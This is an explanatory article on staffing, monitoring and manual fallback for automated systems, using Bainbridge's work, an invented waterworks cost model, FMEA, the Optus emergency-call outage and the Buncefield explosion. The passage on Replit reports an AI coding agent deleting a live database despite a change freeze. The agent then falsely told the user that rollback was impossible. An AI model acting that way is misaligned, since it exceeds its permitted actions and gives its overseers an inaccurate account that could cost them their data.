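# Human monitoring and maintenance of automated systems under reduced staffing

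## What people still do in an automated system

A controller can hold the pressure in a chemical reactor, a computer can set train routes, and a software agent can write and run code, but people still have to monitor and repair these systems and occasionally take over. In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets the targets and reads the results while a computer makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. Organisations that automate usually want fewer people in that role. It is hard to tell from day-to-day running how few are enough, because a crew too small for an emergency can still handle normal operation.

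People still do three jobs in an automated system. Monitoring means watching the system to notice failures and act on them. Maintenance means keeping the equipment fit to run, such as by recalibrating a sensor, replacing a pump or patching software. Manual fallback means keeping a service going by hand when the automation is down, which requires people, skills and equipment. One person often does all three jobs, so a job title is a poor guide to what an organisation loses when it cuts a post. A night operator whose contract mentions only monitoring may also clear the blocked filters, and may be the only person on site who can run the pumps from the local panel.

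Responding to a failure takes three steps. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, judged the staffing of chemical plants by how reliably and how quickly people could detect an incident, diagnose it and recover the plant to a safe state. They were working for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which had noticed chemical sites thinning out their operating teams. The steps draw on a single budget of time, the response window, which runs from the start of a failure to the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. If a helper has to come from somewhere else, the journey comes out of the same budget:

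detection + diagnosis + travel + recovery < response window

Machines can do some of this work. Alarms can detect failures, and automatic containment, meaning any device or software that stops a failure from spreading without human action, can sometimes handle the urgent part of the recovery. For example, a valve that shuts when the chlorine reading is high protects customers before anyone knows what went wrong. Somebody still has to find the cause before reopening the valve, and diagnosis is the step that most often stays with people.

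### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the standard account of why these leftover jobs are harder than they look. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect.

Bainbridge argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to get rid of them by automating every task he can specify. The operator is left with the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", usually with little thought given to how a person will do them. The operator also has to deal with the effects of the designer's mistakes. Bainbridge believed these mistakes were a major source of operating problems, but she could not quantify them because the people who had collected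 figures were reluctant to publish them.

Operators also need practice to take over a plant by hand. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly and in a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and made the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using that knowledge. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would not have.

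The person taking over also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a sense of the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time. And because the automation has usually failed for a reason, the process is probably misbehaving in some unusual way when the operator is out of practice and short of information.

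People's attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour, so monitoring requires an alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If an organisation installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge mentions a study, which she knew from a conference talk, in which performance got worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer was extra work.

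Bainbridge still wanted some failures handled automatically. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Human takeover suits the failures in between, which leave several minutes to work out what is happening. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to take over, may need the most spending on training because operators no longer get any from the work itself.

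Bainbridge argued from other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and ran no experiment of her own for the paper. Much of its standing comes from how well later events have fitted it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute named after her paper, Strauch discusses it in the context of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators to eliminate operator error. He counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her by November 2016 and judged the problems still unsolved, pointing to accidents that illustrate them. These accidents show that the mechanism is real, but because he chose them as illustrations, we can't use them to estimate how often automation with a reduced crew works well.

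Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that systems mostly work because people quietly make up for what the designers failed to imagine. In one of their examples, a new monitoring system for heart surgery could follow a patient's blood pressure only after staff had plugged in cables, labelled channels, zeroed instruments and rearranged the screen. Staff repeated this elaborate routine before every operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also claim that no system could function without this kind of improvisation, but a handful of cases can't establish that. Staffing decisions need only the narrower lesson that a list of official duties will omit such work, so a plan based on that list won't allow time for it.

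*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of actions with little instruction. The task left to users is approving the agent's requests for permission, and after enough requests they stop reading them closely. Users also have their own work to do, which is less true of a control-room operator watching a plant. This is a position paper, and its evidence on agents is early, much of it from developers describing their own experience. There is far more evidence for the older part of the argument, that people lose skills they stop using.

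### How staffing falls

An organisation can end up with fewer people around its automation without anyone deciding to reduce staffing. Planned cuts are more visible. According to HSE's *Human factors* guidance, they often come as part of a reorganisation, under names such as downsizing, delayering or multi-skilling. These names can hide the loss of a particular task, but a planned cut has a date and a person responsible for it, so someone can examine it beforehand.

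Unfilled posts get no such examination. CGL Companies' *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024) reports that the share of security posts vacant in Virginia's state prisons rose from 9.3% in 2013 to 26.9% in 2023. The obstacle was hiring, training and keeping enough officers, not money. The remaining staff worked extra hours, captains did the work of line officers, and the official plans still described staff the department did not have. Prisons differ greatly from automated plants, but control-room staff would recognize these consequences.

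When staffing is thin only at night and on weekends, much maintenance can wait for the day shift, but monitoring and manual fallback can't, since equipment fails at all hours. Managers may also be mistaken about what happens on a lightly supervised shift. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where management had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

The last case is sudden absence, when someone who should be there is ill, stuck in traffic or at the far end of the site. Brabazon and Conlin's questionnaire asks how long the control-room operator may be out of the room, and whether that is longer than the shortest time in which a situation can become unrecoverable. It then asks what happens if the operator is held up by another problem or falls over. One such mishap halves a crew of two, and it leaves nobody on duty if the operator works alone.

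It is hard to establish how much harm reduced staffing does. Brabazon and Conlin found that accident reports rarely list staffing as a cause, though they often mention heavy workload during upsets. The cuts may have been too recent to show up by 2001, or the effect of staffing may be difficult to separate from other causes. Investigators may also take the size of the crew as given and look for faults elsewhere. The lack of accidents attributed to staffing is therefore weak evidence that the cuts are safe. The evidence they did have was modest. Simulator research on nuclear control rooms had found a point at which a reduced team loses control, and there were anecdotes of smaller chemical crews who now shut the plant down after an upset that a larger crew would have recovered from. Shutting down can be safe, but it loses production, and a business case for the cut should include that loss.

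### A seat and an employee

A seat is a working position that someone must fill for stated hours. Seats are easy to confuse with employees when pricing a staffing cut, but one seat filled round the clock takes about five full-time employees. The seat needs 24 × 7 = 168 hours of work a week. After subtracting leave, sickness and training, a reasonable middle figure for a full-time employee is 34 hours a week, averaged over the year, and 168 ÷ 34 is about 4.9.

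Staffing planners call this ratio the relief factor. The *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, derives it the same way, from the net hours an employee works in a year. The result varies with local conditions. For the United Kingdom, the scheduling company soon.works subtracts 28 days of leave, 4.4 of sickness and 3 of training from 261 weekdays, which leaves 1,692 hours a year. Its figure for the United States is 1,961 hours, but it deducts only public holidays, sickness and training, so an American employee who also takes a vacation works fewer hours. The weekly hours in the table are 168 divided by the relief factor, except in the row for the worked example, where the relief factor is calculated from the hours.

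| Setting | Hours worked per employee per week | Employees per round-the-clock seat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.6 | 4.47 | soon.works |
| Worked example | 34 | 4.94 | rounded middle figure |
| Virginia prisons, 2006 | 32.6 | 5.15 | CGL Companies |
| United Kingdom | 32.4 | 5.18 | soon.works |
| Virginia prisons, 2024 | 26.7 | 6.30 | CGL Companies |

Virginia's rise from 5.15 to 6.30 is partly due to turnover. The department had many new officers, and new officers spend many hours in training, when they don't fill a post. High turnover therefore increases the number of officers needed to cover each post, in addition to creating vacancies.

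If one of the five employees leaves and isn't replaced, the other four must cover the seat's 168 hours a week. Their average rises from 33.6 hours actually worked to 42, with no slack for the next illness. The people working those hours must also be qualified. For nuclear sites, *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, defines staffing as enough suitably qualified and experienced people to remain in control under all foreseeable circumstances, so filling a shift with a trainee does not meet the definition.

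### An invented waterworks

A hypothetical waterworks has a controller that chlorinates the water automatically and one operator on site at all times. If the controller adds too much chlorine, the water reaches customers 30 minutes later. Each employee costs $100,000 a year. The managers propose keeping an operator on site for 12 hours a day and relying on an on-call engineer, 40 minutes away, for the other 12.

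Staffing one seat around the clock, as at present, takes about five employees and costs $500,000 a year. Staffing it for 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week, would take about two and a half employees and cost $250,000. The proposal would therefore save about $250,000 a year, minus any on-call pay for the engineer, if someone will take the half-time post.

However, if the serious harm is overdosed water reaching customers' taps, the invented works has only 30 minutes to respond. An operator on site can use all 30 to detect, diagnose and recover. The engineer needs 40 minutes to travel there, so help comes 10 minutes late even if an alarm rings immediately and the cause is obvious on arrival. In practice it may come later, because the engineer arrives without the picture of the plant that Bainbridge's operators took 15 to 30 minutes to form, although a single chlorine doser is simpler to read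 than a chemical plant.

Some regulators allow water treatment plants to run unattended under certain conditions. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), in its policy on prefabricated treatment plants, calls for full-time operators at plants that treat surface water unless the responsible authority has approved an automation plan. It also calls for full manual override, whatever the level of automation. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation*, as it stood in August 2024, a plant may run remotely if an engineering analysis shows that there is enough water in storage to allow time to respond to a problem and resolve it. Unattended plants that treat for acute contaminants also need alarms for out-of-range chemical feed, standby operators and a daily site visit. Suppliers that use surface water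 must first demonstrate the automated system for six months and submit a list of the alarms it produced.

Wisconsin's storage condition in effect requires enough stored water to give staff time to respond. The invented waterworks could meet the same need by holding treated water for well over 40 minutes before release, or by installing a device that stops an overdose when nobody is there. The current proposal does neither, so for half of every day the engineer could only clean up after an overdose.

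## Sorting failures by how soon they show and whether they can be undone

The on-call engineer at the hypothetical works would arrive too late for an overdose but soon enough for a dead lamp in the pump hall, and a wrong date on the daily report would not need a visit. The number of people a site needs at night depends on which of these kinds of failure it can have, so a plan to cut staff should begin by listing the site's possible failures.

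### Making the list

The usual way to list possible failures is to go through the system part by part and ask how each part could fail. A chlorine doser can add too much, too little or nothing, and its sensor can stick at a normal reading. People also cause failures, for example by loading the wrong settings or leaving a valve closed after maintenance. Alarms and shut-off devices belong on the list because they can break without anyone noticing.

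For each failure, planners need to know its detectability, meaning how soon and how surely someone who can act will find out about it, and who that person is. An alarm on a control-room screen works well by day but alerts no one at night if the room is empty. Planners also need to know the response window and the failure's reversibility, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo its effects. Undoing the effects is often harder than correcting the fault. An operator can turn down a doser in a minute but can't take back the water that customers have drunk.

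No list is complete, and lists for AI agents are less complete than most. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because agents are built to work without step-by-step instructions. It is easier to list the agent's permissions, such as which files it can delete, how much money it can spend and whom it can write to, but that list changes whenever someone gives the agent another tool. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a similar difficulty in the European Union's AI Act, which rests on the unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment.

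### Matching a person to each failure

If a failure soon becomes obvious and its effects are easy to undo, a person can review the results afterwards, so nobody has to be on duty when it happens.

A silent failure, one that raises no alarm and comes to light only through a check or through its consequences, needs someone to go and look. Periodic sampling is enough if the harm builds slowly. In the worst case a failure begins just after a check and lasts until the next one, so the whole interval comes out of the response window:

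interval between checks + diagnosis + travel + recovery < response window

The less time there is to undo a failure that raises no alarm, the more often someone has to check for it, until they are in effect watching all the time. Live monitoring also suits failures that raise an alarm but leave only minutes or hours to act, because someone has to be close enough to respond in time.

Some failures do their harm before anyone can respond, because they are either silent or too fast. A person can then help only by approving the action beforehand. This works when the failure begins with a decision, such as a change of settings or an order to delete a file, but a mechanical breakdown such as a broken pump bearing involves no decision to approve. For fast breakdowns like this, the remaining choices are automatic containment, a redesign that gives people more time to respond or, as Bainbridge concluded,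 not building the plant.

The table applies this to the invented waterworks.

| Failure | How staff find out | Response window | Reversible? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily report has the wrong totals | A reader notices the next day | Weeks | Yes, by running it again | Review afterwards |
| Dose drifts slightly off target | Only by testing the water | Months | Mostly, though the money is gone | Periodic sampling |
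| Doser adds far too much chlorine | Alarm within minutes | 30 minutes | Not once customers drink it | Live monitoring |
| New settings raise the dose and disable the alarm | Only by checking the settings or from complaints | 30 minutes | Not once customers drink it | Approval beforehand |

People who must approve many requests stop reading them, so an organisation should save approval for the few actions that need it. Later review catches errors only if they are visible in the results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI systems they often aren't, and that an agent's report on its own work can conceal a failure. An organisation that relies on later review should therefore check the files, accounts or messages the agent has changed, not just its summary.

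### The detection score and its critics

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering method for drawing up such lists. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and carmakers later made it routine in manufacturing. In the common factory version, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. A failure gets a detection score of 1 if existing checks will almost certainly catch it and 10 if they have no chance of catching it. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

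Suppose the staff of the invented works score the slow drift 3 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 168. They score the overdose 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, because it sets off a loud alarm, and these multiply to 60. The team would therefore work on the drift, which wastes chemical, before the overdose, which poisons customers.

Critics have mostly objected to the multiplication. The scores are ranks, and nothing guarantees that a severity of 8 is twice as bad as a severity of 4, so it is unclear what their product measures. Bowles (2003) also noted in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* that the products are unevenly spread and take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their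 joint handbook with a table of action priorities in which severity counts most.

The main problem for staffing is that the score contains no information about time, and changing the arithmetic doesn't fix that. In a factory, detection means finding a defect before the product reaches the customer. The overdose gets its good score because the alarm rings at once, even if the only person who could respond is 40 minutes away. An organisation that already uses FMEA can keep the worksheet and add two columns, measured in minutes or hours, one for the time until somebody able to act knows about the failure and one for the response window.

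### Putting a price on each failure

Where the harm is mainly money, planners can compare staffing options by the loss they expect in an average year:

expected yearly loss = failure rate × (harm per hour × mean hours until stopped + irreversible loss × chance of missing the response window + cost of restoring)

The failure rate is the number of failures a year. Harm per hour is the damage that builds up each hour the failure lasts. The irreversible loss happens only if nobody acts in time. The cost of restoring includes the repair and the work of putting everything back as it was.

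In the invented works, the dose drifts off target twice a year and wastes $500 an hour until somebody corrects it. The other two terms are small enough here to leave out. A drift can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it has been running for half the interval when someone finds it. With weekly checks that is 84 hours:

2 × $500 × 84 = $84,000 a year

With monthly checks, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of 365 hours, and the loss is $365,000. Moving from monthly to weekly checks takes 40 more checks a year and saves $281,000, so it pays if a check costs less than about $7,000. Moving from weekly to daily saves another $72,000 but takes 313 more checks, so it pays only if a check costs less than $230.

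The total cost is lowest when the yearly cost of checking equals the yearly cost of the drift. At $200 a check, with *T* hours between checks, the checks cost $200 × 8,760 ÷ *T* a year and the drift costs $500 × *T*. The two are equal at about 59 hours, or roughly one check every two and a half days. The day shift can do all of these checks, so the drift is no reason to keep anyone on site at night.

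These figures assume that a check always finds the drift, but a careless check can cost nearly as much as a less frequent one. If a weekly check misses the drift one time in five, some drifts run for another week or more, the average duration rises to 126 hours, and the yearly loss rises to $126,000.

Overdoses are rarer and far more expensive. One happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and half of them fall in the hours that the proposed cut would leave unstaffed. If staff miss the window, the works loses $5 million. An operator on site misses it 10% of the time. The on-call engineer misses it 90% of the time, and catches the rest only by happening to be near the works already. The cut changes nothing during the day, so its added cost comes from the other half:

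0.1 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 × (0.9 − 0.1) = $200,000 a year

The wages saved come to about $250,000, so on these figures the cut is worth about $50,000 a year.

Small changes would reverse that result. On-call pay above $50,000 would be enough, as would a loss above $6.25 million per missed overdose, or one overdose every seven years instead of every ten. Including the other failures on the list would also reverse it. A night operator can prevent losses from those too, so counting only overdoses makes the cut look better than it is. An automatic shut-off would strengthen the case for the cut by reducing the added loss to $20,000, if it really worked nine times in ten.

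The failure rate is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Suppose the estimate of 0.1 a year comes from the works' own record of one overdose in ten years. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about once in 400 years to more than once every two years, so the added loss could be anywhere from $5,000 to $1.1 million a year. Managers who present the $50,000 gain without that range overstate its precision.

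### Risks to life

If part of the $5 million represents illness and death, a better estimate of the rate would not settle whether the savings justify the risk, because the company keeps the wages it saves while its customers face the added risk without having agreed to it. Combining the savings and the harm into one total treats the company's gain as if it made up for the harm to customers.

An average also doesn't show when losses occur. With the cut, staff would miss the window about once in 20 years, up from once in 100 now. The chance of no missed overdose in the first five years would be 78%, so managers would probably see five years of savings and conclude that the cut had been safe, even though the risk had risen fivefold.

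British law is stricter than a plain cost comparison. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the courts have expected employers to reduce a risk unless doing so would cost grossly more than the risk warrants. An operator who costs $250,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of expected harm costs 25% more than the harm, which is hard to call gross. If most of that harm is to people, cutting the position could pass the cost comparison but fail the legal test. Many regulators also cap any one person's yearly risk of death, regardless of cost.

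### Why waiting can be worth more

A further reason for caution would apply even if only money were at stake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and the decision-maker will later know more about what the land is worth developed or wild. They showed that it can be right to wait even when developing now has the higher expected benefit, because only someone who hasn't yet built can use the new information. The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Economists call the extra worth of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

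Suppose the invented works could never undo its staffing cut, because the operators would take other jobs. Suppose also that the added loss from overdoses is equally likely to be $50,000 or $350,000 a year, which averages out at the $200,000 calculated earlier. If the works cuts at once, it gains an average of $50,000 a year, or $500,000 over ten years. If it waits a year, finds out which figure is right and cuts only if the loss is $50,000, it gains nothing in the first year and then has an even chance of gaining $200,000 a year for nine years. That averages $900,000, so waiting is worth $400,000 more than cutting at once.

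This depends on learning something during the year. When overdoses come once a decade, a year without one is very weak evidence, so a works that only waited would learn little. It would have to learn from things that happen more often, such as alarms, near misses and timed drills. Wisconsin's six-month demonstration period is useful because it includes a list of alarms.

The same reasoning supports asking for approval before an irreversible action. The pause takes a few minutes, and someone may spot a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. If the approver has no new information and no time to look for any, the pause does little good.

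### The Optus outage

Early on 18 September 2025, engineers working for the Australian telecoms company Optus made a change that blocked emergency calls for 14 hours, although they could have reversed it in minutes. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*, which covers the final report of a Senate inquiry, links the outage to several deaths.

TelSoc's *News and Events* gives a detailed summary of the independent review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott, a transport and infrastructure executive. Nokia, a contractor, was upgrading a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, at an exchange in South Australia. The engineers locked the gateway there without diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls dropped briefly and then rerouted. Emergency calls, which Australians make by dialling 000 ("Triple Zero"), did not reroute in the same way. Of 605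 callers, 150 got through, 66 of them over rival networks, and 455 never connected.

Optus gave the Senate a timeline, which Information Age reproduced. The lock began at 12:17 a.m., and the first emergency call failed a minute later. The South Australian ambulance service alerted Optus at 1:15 p.m. Optus declared a major incident at 1:51 p.m., and Nokia unlocked the exchange at 2:31 p.m. Detection therefore took 13 of the 14 hours. Faster diagnosis or repair could have saved little more than an hour.

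The failure did produce some warnings. Within half an hour of the lock, engineers at both companies had opened tickets about failing calls, but the data did not identify them as emergency calls. Nokia attributed the first alert to the planned work. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a regional failure did not show up. Telstra, the rival company that answers 000 calls, also missed the failure. According to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, it told the inquiry that 66 extra calls spread over 14 hours were "not discernible". Five customers then rang Optus and described the problem correctly, but the call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on.

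A few test calls from affected phones after the lock would probably have exposed the failure that night. Optus used test calls in the afternoon to confirm the repair. Carriers have to keep non-genuine emergency calls to a minimum, but testing after each risky change would add only a handful. Under the classification above, this failure needed a prompt check after the change, because the ordinary alarms could not show which calls were failing.

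The change had also gone through approval. Nokia's staff chose a written procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include diverting the traffic, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia rated the change "no impact", so it did not get a deeper engineering review or go to the senior board that examines high-risk work. Nokia told Optus that the work would go ahead that night, received no answer and proceeded. If a change's category determines who reviews it, a wrong category keeps it from the people who might have corrected it. Someone should therefore check a sample of the changes that staff mark harmless.

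Schott blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, objects that the engineer did follow the procedure, which reviewers had approved, and that Schott never asked why the low-risk rating had seemed reasonable at the time. This criticism is reasonable. An engineer had chosen to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution", although the team had left the equipment connected in six earlier upgrades of the same kind. Telling such a person to be more careful could easily lead to the same mistake. It would be more useful to add a step to the procedure that requires someone to confirm where emergency calls would go.

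Even without noticing the fault, the planners could have limited the damage by doing the work in one night. Schott could not explain why they had spread it over two. According to the review, the gateway would have stayed locked for about six hours if they had used one night. That would have reduced the hours until stopped in the loss formula without requiring extra staff.

Optus had another outage on 11 September 2026, which lasted 76 minutes (Reuters, *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*, The Straits Times) and affected ordinary calls as well as some emergency ones. A fault that interrupts everyone's calls is much easier to notice, although the two outages may have differed in other ways.

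### Do reversible actions need anyone?

Undoing an action does not always undo its effects, so a person who watches only the irreversible actions can miss failures that do lasting harm. At Optus, Nokia unlocked the exchange within minutes of the order, but the people who had called for an ambulance during the night had still not received one through those calls. Watching only the irreversible actions would save a great deal of work, since Anthropic estimates that they make up only 0.8% of agent actions, or eight a day for an agent that takes 1,000 a day.

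Optus needed people and time to deal with even the effects it could do something about. It had to find the callers and ask whether they were safe. Nokia searched its records for failed emergency calls and found none, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that keeps the records. The first estimate, according to Information Age, was 10 affected customers. By the evening it was 100, and later that night engineers found another 524 who might have been affected. The first welfare call went out at 8:34 p.m., six hours after the repair. ACMA (2026), the communications regulator, has taken Optus to court over alleged breaches on 1,005 occasions.

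Lost data can sometimes be restored completely, but someone has to know that it can. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent deleted the live production database, although he had declared a freeze on changes and told it not to change any code without permission.

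When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who believed the agent would have lost the data. An organisation that relies on undoing mistakes therefore needs somebody who has learned the recovery procedure from a source other than the agent and has practised it.

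The rule requiring Lemkin's permission was also only an instruction, and the agent was technically able to delete the live data without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit afterwards began automatically separating development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. With these changes, the system's permissions enforce the limit, so it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

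A rollback can also discard good work. Replit's returns the application to an earlier checkpoint and removes everything done since, so the longer an error stays hidden, the more work is lost. Backups also expire. Suppose an office checks its records every 30 days and keeps each backup for 14. If a silent error is equally likely to begin at any time between checks, there is a 16 in 30 chance that it will be more than 14 days old when someone finds it. By then every remaining backup contains the error, so the office would lose data even though its backups work.

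The number of mistakes also affects whether they can be undone in time. A faulty update at one site is a minor nuisance if an engineer can restore the site in two hours. But if software sends the same update to 200 sites overnight, restoring them all takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of work for one person. Each update can still be undone, but the organisation doesn't have enough staff to undo them all before the harm becomes serious. A plan that relies on undoing mistakes has to include enough people to reverse the largest batch of changes the automation can make before somebody checks them.

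Small reversible steps can also add up to leave staff little time to respond to a failure. Suppose the invented works builds a tank that holds ten hours of treated water, and installs a program that saves electricity by letting the tank fall by one hour's supply each night. Staff can reverse any single step by running the pumps for longer, so someone reviewing each night's change on its own would find nothing wrong. After nine nights, only one hour of supply is left. If the pumps fail then, the town runs out of water in an hour, and the on-call engineer has 20 minutes left after driving to the works.

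Optus had made an earlier change of this sort. Some Google phones had trouble reconnecting to 000 after a failed call, so the company cut the time a phone spends trying one route from 600 seconds to 10. TelSoc reports that the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another network during the outage. Optus could reverse both the timer setting, which it has since done, and the lock on the gateway, but the calls failed while both were in force. A person who reviews changes one at a time will miss such combinations, so someone also has to check how all the changes work together. For the tank, the works could set a minimum of six hours' supply and require an operator's approval to go below it.

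## Checking whether automatic containment can be relied on

An automatic valve that closes whenever the chlorine reading is too high could take over the most urgent part of the night operator's job at the invented waterworks. With only the on-call engineer at night, overdoses cost the works an average of $225,000 a year, because the engineer misses nine in ten of them. Engineers rate such a valve by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A valve that fails once in 100 demands would cut the loss to $2,250 a year, and one that fails once in ten would cut it to $22,500.

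An operator on site misses one overdose in ten, and those misses cost $25,000 a year over the same night hours. Even the poor valve is therefore about as good as the operator, and the better one is ten times as good. With the better valve in place, keeping the operator as well would reduce the loss from $2,250 to $250 but cost $250,000 in wages. The wages are 125 times the harm prevented, which a British court would probably accept as grossly disproportionate even if all the harm was to people.

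### The best case for removing people

An automatic valve can close within seconds at any hour, before anyone has reached the site or diagnosed the fault. Operators can't respond to fast failures that quickly, however many are on duty.

Passive designs go further because they work without a sensor, a signal or a power supply. The hypothetical works could replace its dosing pump with one too small to deliver a harmful dose, whatever the controller's settings. Nobody would then have to respond to an overdose at night. A wall around a fuel tank is also passive, because it holds a spill even if nobody notices.

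Investigators sometimes recommend more automatic protection even after automatic protection has failed. In 2005 a fuel tank overflowed at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. The official investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* devotes its first 16 recommendations to keeping fuel inside the tanks and calls for "high integrity systems" to do this.

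The tank that overflowed at Buncefield already had an automatic shut-off, and supervisors were on duty all night. Neither prevented the explosion.

### What happened at Buncefield

The fullest account of the causes is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which HSE and the Environment Agency published after the criminal trials. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6:50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December 2005. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room, and three alarms were set at successively higher levels. A separate switch, set above the alarms, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm.

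At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank went on filling, so none of the three alarms sounded. The switch did not work either. At 5:37 a.m. petrol began spilling from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers waiting to load and members of the public outside the depot noticed the cloud and alerted staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m., and the cloud exploded almost immediately.

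The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire lasted five days. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The first spill came two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The supervisors had time to stop the flow, but they were relying on the alarms to know when to act. An operator who depends on the same instrument as the automation adds little protection when that instrument fails.

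### Does the device cover this failure?

A protective device stops only the failures its designers had in mind. The chlorine valve at the invented works responds to a high reading, so it does nothing when the doser stops and untreated water flows through, or when the chlorine sensor sticks at a normal value during an overdose. Planners should include sensor failures in their list of failures and mark the ones the device would stop.

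Gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of the device. Suppose the valve fails once in 100 demands but can detect only 80% of overdoses, because the other 20% involve a stuck sensor. The yearly loss is then:

$225,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = $46,800

A valve ten times as reliable would reduce this only to about $45,000. The money would be far better spent on a second sensor, which could reveal that the first had stuck.

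Staff can also be wrong about what a control does. The Buncefield screens showed a red emergency "stop" button that was supposed to close all the valves beside the tanks. Nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. Two of the depot's three incoming pipelines were controlled from elsewhere. Unless the high-level switch stopped them automatically, staff had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on a neighbouring site to stop them in an emergency. An inspector who asked a supervisor to demonstrate an emergency stop would have found both problems in one visit.

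### Is it switched on and correctly configured?

The Buncefield switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. TAV Engineering, which made the switch, had not explained this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was to prevent tampering and installed the switch without the padlock. After the periodic tests, the lever either stayed in a position that disabled the switch or was free to fall into it.

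A record of those tests would have looked reassuring, even though each test could show that the switch worked and then leave it unable to work afterwards. A useful test therefore ends with someone confirming that the device is back in service, preferably someone other than the person who ran the test. How often to test is a question for the maintenance plan.

Managers at the depot also kept tanks in use when they knew the protection was missing. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the replacement did not arrive until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a switch for at least nine months.

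Such gaps can cancel the benefit of a good device. If the invented waterworks leaves its valve, which fails 1 time in 100, out of service for three months of the year, the average loss rises from $2,250 to about $58,000, more than twice the loss with an operator and no valve. Beyond about 37 days out of service a year, the valve does worse than the operator. Before cutting the night post, the managers should decide what to do when the valve is broken, such as bringing an operator back at night or storing treated water until someone has tested it.

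Passive protection needs checking too, although less often. Walls around the Buncefield tanks were meant to hold any spill, but several leaked badly at the joints, where the builders had not fitted the strips that keep liquid in. Burning fuel, foam and firefighting water escaped, and pollutants reached the groundwater. Staff had seen leaks in one of the walls before the fire, but nobody had repaired them. The operating company had nevertheless told regulators that the site complied with industry codes. One wall that had been built properly, with metal strips in its joints, withstood the fire without leaking much or needing anyone to act that night.

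### Is it independent of what failed?

Two protections are much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the invented works installs two shut-off valves, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

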